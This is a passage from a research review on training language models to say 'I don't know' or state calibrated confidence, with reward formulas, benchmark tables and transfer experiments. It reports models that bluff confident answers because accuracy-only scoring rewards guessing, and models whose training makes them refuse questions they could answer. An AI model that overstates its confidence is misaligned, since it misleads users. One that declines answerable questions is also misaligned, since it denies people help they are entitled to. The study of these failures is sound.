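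Measuring agreement among repeated answers, inventing facts and using ordinary text all reduce the need for an answer key during training, but testing still requires one. If a fine-tuned model answers "I don't know" to a question about the taliwi gong, it may have detected that it lacks the fact, or it may now decline every question that contains an unusual word. To find out which, someone who knows the answers has to ask it about other Murut customs, including some that the original model could describe correctly.

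## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

Fine-tuning requires someone to decide which training questions should be answered "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the developer decides only how much to reward a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The model attempts each question several times and abstains in a few of those attempts, if only because the prompt allows it. If an abstention gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, the model will learn to abstain more on questions it usually gets wrong, even though nobody has written an uncertain answer for it to copy.

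### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention $t$, where $0 < t < 1$. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average by answering and $t$ by abstaining, so answering is the better choice only when $p > t$.

Exams more often subtract marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that this comes to the same thing. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ leaves a correct answer worth 1, makes an abstention worth 0, and makes a wrong answer worth

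$$-\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average for answering if abstaining earns 0.75 | Average for answering if errors cost 3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Abstain |

Scoring by accuracy alone sets $t$ to zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

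Training with a reward also affects guessing differently from training by imitation. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in an unfamiliar group, and its guesses are right 20% of the time. R-Tuning would teach it to keep guessing on about 20% of them. If abstaining earns a reward of $t$, then abstaining on a share $a$ of the group earns $at + 0.2(1-a)$ per question on average. For any $t$ above 0.2, the model earns the most by abstaining on the whole group ($a = 1$).

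But the same reasoning can make the model answer when it shouldn't. Suppose it is right on 90% of trivia questions and 20% of questions about local customs, and that customs make up 5% of the training questions. If it can't distinguish the two kinds, its best estimate of being right is 86.5% for every question, so with $t = 0.75$ it maximises its expected reward by answering them all. It would earn more by declining the customs questions, but it can learn to do so only if it contains a signal that separates them from the trivia.

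### How benchmarks score abstention

Developers can choose any $t$ for training, but the tests the public uses to compare models mostly set it to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, language models grade answers to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, so a bluff can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

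Developers use scores on these tests to choose between training methods and models, even if they don't train on the tests themselves. A method that reduces hallucination by making a model abstain more will usually lower the model's accuracy, which makes the method harder to adopt. The survey shows that this incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly any developer has responded to it.

No single value of $t$ would suit every question, because making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, whereas an invented capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if the stated scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right.

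To see how this changes incentives, they tested four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a simple check. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it:

| Model | Scoring unstated, errors cost 0 | Scoring unstated, errors cost 1 | Scoring stated, errors cost 0 | Scoring stated, errors cost 1 |
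|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question doesn't state the scoring, the difference between the first two scores is the error rate. The check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would show only the decline. When the question states the scoring, the check improved every score. At zero penalty, though, the improvement comes from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

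Merely stating a penalty of 1 for errors raised all four models' scores, so they could adjust to the penalty to some extent. But they didn't adjust enough to a penalty of 3 or 9. Without the check, every model then scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models suggests that a model can abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. When the scoring rule was not stated, the older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. When the instructions specified that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The additional attempts covered about 62% of the test but raised accuracy by only 6 points, so about 9% of them were right, compared with 43%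 of the answers it had originally chosen to give.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstention forces a yes-or-no choice at a threshold that the developer sets. A model that states a confidence lets users choose their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and reward it with

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

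where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and otherwise lowers the reward, so for any given answer the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 20% chance of being right receives 0.04 on average if it states 20% confidence and −0.45 if it states 90%.

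Other scoring rules that encourage honest confidence can favour deliberately wrong answers. If the logarithm of the probability replaces the squared error, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$. It could get zero by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the squared error avoids this because it is bounded.

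The grader can compare the model's stated confidence with whether each answer was right, so this method avoids the difficulty that Bengs and colleagues found in training a model to report its own ignorance. But the reward doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a question has several valid answers and the grader accepts only one, the model learns to report low confidence even though it isn't ignorant.

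Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two documents. They supplied eight documents with each question and left out neither, one or both of the necessary ones. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six untrained sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance:

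| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA ranking | Untrained accuracy | Untrained ECE | Untrained ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 54% | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 66% | 53.9% | 24 points | 58% |
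| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy. On the untrained sets, the model's confidence separated better answers from worse ones about as well as on HotpotQA, but its overall level no longer matched the model's accuracy, and ECE was seven times as large. Calibration on these sets was still much better than in the original model, whereas a reward for correctness alone made it worse.

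These are averages over six quite different sets, so we can learn little from them about obscure facts. The missing information in HotpotQA is also unusual, because the model can look through the documents in its prompt and find that one is missing, but it can't search its training text in the same way.

Damani and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems, where ECE was 10 points with the confidence reward and 26 with a reward for correctness alone. In one version, they first fine-tuned the model on uncertainty analyses that another model had written for 500 answers. The confidence reward improved calibration without this step. Adding it gave the best calibration but sharply reduced the model's accuracy on tasks it had not been trained on, possibly because it lost some of what it had learned earlier.

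### Using agreement between answers

Grading against an answer key gives a lucky guess full credit. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) adds a reward based on how consistent the model's answers are. The model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second program then groups the answers by meaning. A "sure" answer earns a point if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and an "unsure" answer earns one if its group contains fewer.

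If seven of the ten answers to a question are "Florence", two are "Rome" and one is "Siena", the model should be sure when it says Florence and unsure when it says Rome. A separate reward for correct answers prevents the model from earning the full reward by repeating one wrong answer, so the method still needs an answer key.

An and Xu trained models on ParaRel, the short factual questions from the R-Tuning experiments. They counted "unsure" as an abstention and used a combined score for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones. Two other methods in the table take their labels from semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of repeated answers vary. They use the same training data, but one imitates the labels and the other learns from rewards:

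| Model and method | ParaRel (trained) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, imitation of entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward from entropy labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward for each answer's agreement | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation of entropy labels | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward from entropy labels | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
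| Qwen2.5 7B, reward for each answer's agreement | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

Imitation training and reward training scored about the same on ParaRel, but reward training scored 7 to 27 points higher on the datasets not used in training. R-Tuning, which also works by imitation, had the highest ParaRel score for both models but scored 16 to 28 points below An and Xu's method on every other dataset. This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to abstain in a way that generalises better than fine-tuning does, but the tests are all short factual or science questions in English.

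Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, turn agreement into a numerical target. They sample several answers to each question, represent each answer as a vector, and compute an entropy score $s$ that rises as the vectors spread out. The score has no natural scale, so they convert it to a probability of error,

$$u^{*} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}},$$

and choose $A$ and $B$ to fit a set of graded answers. The model then reasons about an answer it has already given and states its uncertainty $u$. The reward is 1 minus the gap between $u$ and $u^{*}$, with all gaps under 0.05 treated as 0.05.

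Training Qwen2.5-7B with the entropy target on TriviaQA and Natural Questions reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on those sets from 42.0 points to 7.2, compared with 15.7 for a reward based on the Brier score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, ECE was 3.2 points with the entropy target and 33.3 with the Brier reward, which was no better than the original model's 32.2. Both trained models ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well on GSM8K, at about 67%, so the difference in ECE again came from their level of confidence.

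Damani and colleagues had found that a Brier reward did improve calibration on tasks the model wasn't trained on. They trained answers and confidence together, whereas Jenane and colleagues kept the answers fixed, which may explain the disagreement. Testing on only one dataset outside the training data also gives weak evidence, because a model's average confidence can match its accuracy on one dataset by luck.

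### Why fixed rewards for abstention can fail

The threshold rule describes the best behaviour under a reward, but training may not reach it. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

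Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, argue that a fixed reward for abstaining goes wrong at both extremes. Suppose abstaining earns 0.8 and the model makes eight attempts at each of two questions:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward | Effect on abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | Discouraged |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.625 | Encouraged |

On the hard question, the rewards for the five abstentions exceed the average by a total of 0.875, while the reward for the one right answer exceeds it by only 0.375. Training therefore pushes the model more strongly towards abstaining than towards the right answer. The model may end up abstaining on problems it could have learned to solve.

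The complaint about the easy question is less convincing. An abstention scores above the group average exactly when $t$ exceeds the model's accuracy on the attempts it answers. Here that accuracy is 6 out of 7, or 86%, so the model should also answer under the threshold rule.

UCPO replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the shares of right ($r$), wrong ($w$) and uncertain ($u$) attempts. It multiplies the push towards right answers by

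$$\gamma = \frac{w}{u+w}(1-u) - \frac{r}{r+w}\,u$$

and applies the result to abstentions. In the examples, $\gamma$ is 0.33 for the easy question and −0.10 for the hard one, so UCPO encourages abstaining on the easy question and discourages it on the hard one.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, fixed rewards of 0.5 or more pushed Llama towards abstaining on everything, while Qwen3, for which the problems were easier, hardly abstained. UCPO avoided both outcomes. It raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 75.6% with ordinary GRPO to 79.6% for Qwen3, and from 20.1% to 28.5% for Llama.

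On multiple-choice exams, scores rose from 73.5% to 79.7% and from 49.3% to 58.6%. But a combined score that also penalises excessive caution fell from 73.0 to 70.8 for Qwen3 and from 49.3 to 43.1 for Llama. This drop would be expected from a method that encourages a model to abstain on questions it usually gets right.

UCPO also discards any question on which the answered attempts are all right or all wrong. When the model lacks a fact completely, its answers are usually all wrong, so UCPO trains it mainly on facts and problems that it gets right only some of the time.

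### Stating how cautious to be

An open rubric can be used in training as well as testing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026) train one model at five values of $t$ from 0 to 0.8, and add an instruction to each problem to match the value of $t$. They tell the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer when $t$ is 0, and to be careful and avoid guessing when $t$ is 0.8.

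They also found that ordinary methods can collapse into constant abstention. Once a model almost always abstains, it produces so few right answers that training barely pushes it back. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

$$(1-t)\log P(\text{right}) + t\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{wrong})\bigr).$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the push to keep solving problems stays strong.

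This changes what the model should do below the threshold. If it is right with probability $p$ whenever it answers, a short calculation shows that it should still always answer when $p \ge t$, but when $0 < p < t$ it should answer a share $(1-t)/(1-p)$ of the time. With $t = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, that is 40% of attempts. Training with this objective leaves some guessing in place but is more stable.

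Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 points. In a test at $t = 0.4$, the smaller model abstained on every training problem after training with a standard method. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%. GracefulRL also solved more problems with fewer errors than a model that was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and abstained when its confidence was below a chosen level.

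### Reasoning models that stopped abstaining

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct answers only. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. The sets included over 35,000 questions that nobody could answer as asked. In one such question, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog but doesn't state its weight.

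Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Both had learned largely by imitating written-out reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Tülu 3 provides better evidence of that effect because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference training increased its abstention on most kinds of question, and the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it.

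Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. The threshold rule predicts this for $t = 0$, because doubt doesn't affect the reward. Longer reasoning generally raised accuracy without improving abstention, and sometimes made abstention worse, though results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Later results suggest that the problem lies in the reward rather than in reasoning. Arora and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on the Qwen3 4B model they had trained only on mathematics. Its score, which balances missed abstentions against unnecessary ones, rose from 0.472 at $t = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $t = 0.8$. The developer's own instruction-following version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.590. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the cautious instruction, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt alone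 can increase abstention. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, compared with under 3% for o4-mini.

AbstentionBench provides little evidence about rare knowledge, because a model can detect from the question itself that the dog's weight is missing, whereas the wording of a question about a Murut funeral doesn't show that the model has never learned the answer.

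### Subjects that nobody can grade

All these rewards depend at some point on questions with known answers. Researchers train on mathematics partly because it has many such questions. But a model's uncertainty about a mathematical problem comes partly from its attempt to solve it. Arora and colleagues' model abstained after finding a mistake in its derivation or running out of techniques to try. A model has no derivation to check when it is recalling a fact about a subject its training data barely covers, such as how often mourners strike a gong.

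If no training question concerns Murut customs, no reward depends on the model's answers about them, and its behaviour on that subject comes entirely from the rest of its training. Hiring people to write such questions would help, but an automatic grader might have the same gaps as the model. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A grader with no answer key and no information about the taliwi gong could reward a fluent but invented answer.

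In OpenAI's 2025 summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues suggest that it can be easier for a model to admit ignorance when it knows nothing about a subject than when it knows a little. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge its confidence. But a question in an unknown language is easy to recognise, whereas the taliwi question is in Malay, which a model may know well without knowing anything about the gong.

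Agreement between answers can partly make up for the missing answer key, because a developer can measure it on any question. Jenane and colleagues need graded answers only to set $A$ and $B$, so they could in principle compute training targets for ungraded questions about funerals. Those targets would be wrong wherever the model makes the same mistake every time, as it may when it replaces a local custom with a better-known one. The model would then receive the highest reward for stating the mistake confidently.

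## Whether trained uncertainty carries over to untrained subjects

If nobody has written training questions about a subject, a model can express doubt about it only by carrying over doubt it learned elsewhere. The third step of the pessimistic argument is that this doesn't happen, so developers need examples on every missing subject. Researchers can test this by training a model on one set of questions and testing it on another. Their results conflict, partly because the second set can differ from the first in several ways.

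### Four distances

Suppose a developer trains a model to admit ignorance on English trivia questions. The test could then move away from them in four ways:

- **A new question set on the same subject**, such as a different trivia quiz.
- **A new subject**, such as funeral customs, with questions of the same kind in the same language.
- **A new kind of task**, such as mathematics problems.
- **A new language**, such as the same trivia in Malay.

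The dispute about underrepresented subjects is over whether trained uncertainty carries over to new subjects and new languages. A model that expresses uncertainty well on another trivia quiz may only have learned what hard trivia looks like. A new kind of task, such as algebra, brings a different source of uncertainty, because a model can know everything it needs to solve a problem and still make a mistake in the working. If a model trained on trivia expresses uncertainty poorly on algebra, that doesn't show it would also do so on funeral customs.

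Even a subject left out of fine-tuning can be an easier test than it looks, because the model may know it from pretraining. R-Tuning's untrained MMLU subjects, for example, were exam subjects, which textbooks and revision websites cover at length. A model can learn from this material which facts in a subject are basic and which are obscure. For Murut funerals, it lacks both the fine-tuning examples of doubt and most of this background. A closer test, which the main experiments so far have not run in full, would fine-tune a model on well-covered subjects, test it on thinly covered ones, and check the coverage by counting documents.

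### Early experiments

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) took a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from a source it had never seen. A separate program, called a calibrator, decided which questions the model should answer. They trained the calibrator on examples from one unfamiliar source and tested it on another. With the calibrator, the model could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on its own probabilities. Mistakes on one unfamiliar source therefore helped to predict mistakes on another. But the model had a passage to read, so the experiment mainly tested reading rather than knowledge.

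Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, its confidence was off by about 16 percentage points on average, roughly half the error of always guessing its average accuracy from training. On multiplication and division, it was off by about 19 points, more than twice the error of the constant guess. The constant guess did well there because the model's accuracy happened to be close to its training average. Beating a constant guess is a weak test, and whether a model passes it can depend on how hard the new questions are.

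In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, using labels from repeated attempts at each question. Predictors trained on trivia partly carried over to other tasks, including mathematics and programming, but were poorly calibrated on them. The predicted chance of a correct answer also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document, which suggests that the predictor was responding to the information available and not just to the topic.

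Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that training on about a thousand answers graded right or wrong was enough to beat methods that need no training, provided the training could adjust the model's own parameters. Collecting a thousand graded answers is practical for trivia, but that number is close to the size of the whole MSQA test.

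### Ranking carries over better than calibration

A model's confidence can be useful on new questions by ranking right answers above wrong ones or by matching the actual share of right answers. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that ranking carries over more easily.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as web search along the way. They recorded the probabilities the model gave its tokens at each step and summarised them in 48 statistics, such as how much confidence varied within a step and how it changed between steps. A simple formula then turned these into a probability that the final answer was right. The table compares formulas trained on another set of questions with formulas trained on the test set's own kind of question. "Ranking" is again the chance that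 a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained directly | Ranking, transferred | Ranking, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 7.0 points | 8.2 points | 73% | 73% |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 30.4 points | 10.2 points | 63% | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 8.1 points | 4.8 points | 79% | 82% |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 50.4 points | 3.1 points | 65% | 64% |

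Transfer between the two factual question sets lost almost nothing. In the last row, the ranking was also as good as with direct training, but the calibration error was very large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice. A simpler explanation is that Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. A formula fitted to an agent's success rate on ordinary exam questions will predict far too many right answers there, even if it still ranks the answers well.

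If that is right, a few graded answers from the new set might be enough to lower the model's confidence to the right level. This partly supports the pessimistic argument. A model might learn from other subjects which of its answers about funeral customs are more doubtful, but someone would still have to grade some of them to find out whether the doubtful ones are right 60% of the time or 6%.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit*, they trained a small program to read a model's internal activations while it worked on a problem and to stop it when success looked unlikely. A program trained on the school problems in GSM8K did nearly as well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but both transferred programs beat all the other methods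 tested. The two sets differ greatly in difficulty, with one model solving 87% of the school problems and 16% of the competition problems. This mattered little because the test fixed the share of problems to abandon and measured accuracy on the rest, so the program only had to rank problems by their chance of success. Because both sets are mathematics, the result is weak evidence about subjects where a model lacks facts.

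*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) tested confidence predictions on questions increasingly different from the training data. Kale trained classifiers on the internal activations of five open models to predict, before the model answered, how likely it was to be right. To improve these predictions, he trained the classifiers to match a second classifier that had seen the activations after the answer. With 500 training examples, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 19 points on new questions from the same set, 27 on a different set in the same domain, and 56 in a different domain. The three domains were factual recall, logic and mathematics. More examples didn't reliably reduce the error across domains, where it stayed between 56 and 63 points.

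These errors are large. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. A classifier that always gave 50% confidence would have an ECE of at most 15 points, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The cross-domain classifiers must have given extreme confidences that were often badly wrong. However, facts, logic and mathematics are different kinds of task, and a simple classifier may fail to transfer even where a retrained model would succeed. The results are evidence against a single measure of confidence that works for everything a model does, but they don't show whether uncertainty carries over from one factual subject to another.

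### Telling transfer from blanket refusal

A model that has merely become more reluctant to answer will make fewer errors on any subject, including ones it never trained on. A test of abstention that uses only questions the model can't answer doesn't distinguish this reluctance from a learned ability to recognise missing knowledge.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions on an untrained subject and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Here are two ways that training could change it:

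| Model | Declined, of the 60 it would get wrong | Declined, of the 40 it would get right | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Blanket refusal | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Transfer | 45 (75%) | 5 (12.5%) | 35 | 15 | 70% |

Both trained models decline three-quarters of the questions they would get wrong, which cuts wrong answers from 60 to 15. But the blanket refuser also declines 30 questions it would get right, while the other model declines only 5. The test should therefore compare a model's refusal rates on questions it could and couldn't answer within the same new subject.

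A gap between the two rates doesn't prove that training taught the model anything new, because the original model's probabilities may already have separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. Training could have made the model decline more often without making it any better at choosing what to decline. To check, the tester can make the original model decline its 50 least probable answers and count how many of the 60 wrong ones that removes. If it also removes 45, training didn't improve the model's choice of what to decline.

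#### Refusal training on a harder test

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) report enough figures in *Do I Really Know?* to apply the first of these tests. They trained Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model, on TriviaQA in two ways. One was refusal training similar to R-Tuning. The other, called VeriFY, trains the model to answer a question, pose and answer a related one, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers conflict. The training leaves out any step that contains a false answer, so that the model learns to check its answers without learning the false ones.

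The percentages for HotpotQA below are estimates worked out from the published precision and recall. They assume that the original model attempted nearly every question and that training changed few answers except by turning them into refusals:

| Training | TriviaQA, declined when it would be wrong | TriviaQA, declined when it would be right | HotpotQA, declined when it would be wrong | HotpotQA, declined when it would be right |
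|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 69% | 17% | 82% | 58% |
| Self-checking | 54% | 6% | 50% | 19% |

The refusal-trained model declined a larger share of the questions it would have got wrong on the untrained set than on the trained one. But it also declined more than half of the untrained-set questions it could have answered, and the gap between the two rates fell from 52 points to 24. Much of the apparent transfer was a general rise in refusals. The self-checking model's gap fell less, from about 48 points to 31, possibly because comparing two answers doesn't require the model to recognise a subject as unfamiliar. Self-checking would still miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

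#### Refusals that rise and fall together

The most negative result comes from Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, in which a model reads a document and answers a question about a particular period. Some questions have no answer, such as who Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967 (she had divorced in 1965). They then tested the models on three other question sets, using versions that include unanswerable questions: HellaSwag (common sense), MMLU (exams) and SQuAD (answering from a passage).

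Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the easier TimeQA questions consistently increased correct refusals, but in their own results the smaller model's correct refusals on SQuAD fell from 1,266 to 1,052. More importantly, correct and wrong refusals rose together or fell together in nine of the twelve comparisons (two models, two levels of TimeQA and three test sets). For example, the larger model's correct refusals on HellaSwag rose from 7 to 33, out of 240 unanswerable questions, while its wrong refusals rose from 44 to 134. In two of the other three comparisons, correct refusals rose and wrong ones fell, and in the third the opposite happened.

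After reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost stopped abstaining on the new sets. On SQuAD it declined 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions, compared with 1,266 before any training. The reward probably explains much of this. A fully right answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and everything else earned 0 or partial credit. Only 12.4% of the easier questions had no answer. A model that couldn't tell which questions these were would earn 0.124 on average by abstaining and about $0.876 \times 2p$ by answering, where $p$ is its chance of being right when an answer exists. Answering therefore earns more whenever $p$ exceeds about 7%. When the researchers made half of the questions unanswerable, that threshold rose to 50%, and the model ended up abstaining on every question.

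Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to carry over to new domains, and the evidence supports this for this kind of training. But training on TimeQA teaches a model to detect that a document doesn't contain an answer, which it can do without detecting which facts it has memorized. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against methods such as R-Tuning, which base their training examples on which questions the model already answers correctly.

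#### Measuring both kinds of refusal

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on *Minecraft*, a video game whose makers keep adding features. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern features documented after March 2025, which are missing from the supplied documents and, as far as the researchers could establish, from the models' training data. The other 700 questions are answerable and concern older features. The test separately scores the share of unanswerable questions on which a model admits that it lacks the information and the share of answerable questions that it attempts. A model that declined every question would get 100% on the first score and 0% on the second.

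The researchers also tried to stop models from passing by noticing odd wording. They generated both kinds of question with the same program and removed any that contained words such as "new" or "recently". Otherwise, a model could learn to decline questions that look unusual, which would again resemble transfer.

Thakur and colleagues also had to decide what counts as admitting ignorance. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the armour first appeared in the documentation in July 2025. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, then described golden horse armour instead. They count Qwen's answer as a failure because the model had no grounds for saying that the item didn't exist, although a more lenient scorer would have counted it as an abstention.

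Across 27 models, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with admitting ignorance. This suggests that models don't learn to admit ignorance simply by knowing more. *Minecraft* is a well-covered subject, though, so the test, like the invented dissertation titles, involves missing facts within it rather than an entirely missing subject.

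### A test on a new subject

*Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to changing only the subject between training and testing. The researchers asked each model every question ten times and classed a question as known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if none were. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 known and 500 unknown questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, neither of which specialises in medicine. Their test sets included BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

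For comparison, they trained a second version of each model on the same questions but always with an answer. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trained) | Always answer | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| TriviaQA (trained) | Abstain when appropriate | 60% | 11% | 30% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Always answer | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Abstain when appropriate | 40% | 13% | 47% |

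On TriviaQA, abstention training removed 62% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. On the biomedical questions, it removed 69% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. The gap between the share of wrong answers removed and the share of right answers removed narrowed only from 44 points to 38, so most of the model's ability to choose what to decline carried over to the biomedical questions. When the original model was only told that it could abstain, it got 38% of the biomedical questions right and 35% wrong, which is fewer right and more wrong than the trained model.

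This is the best evidence here against the claim that each subject needs its own examples, but it has two weaknesses. First, every question came with a passage, which might contain the answer, contradict what the model had learned in training, or be unhelpful. The model was supposed to abstain only if the passage was unhelpful and it couldn't answer correctly without one. Much of the improvement could have come from learning to detect unhelpful passages. Kim and colleagues also tested a larger model that they had only prompted to abstain. When given an unhelpful passage, it declined 43% of the questions it could answer correctly without a passage, so its refusals depended heavily on the passage.

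Second, the fine-tuning didn't include biomedicine, but the model's earlier training data probably did, since medical research and health advice are common on the web. The experiment suggests that trained uncertainty can carry over between subjects in that data, but it can't show whether it carries over to subjects the data barely covers.

### Borrowing another model's examples

Developers could avoid much of the cost of finding a model's gaps if examples made for one model worked for another. Altinisik and colleagues tested this by training models on self-checking examples that other models had generated:

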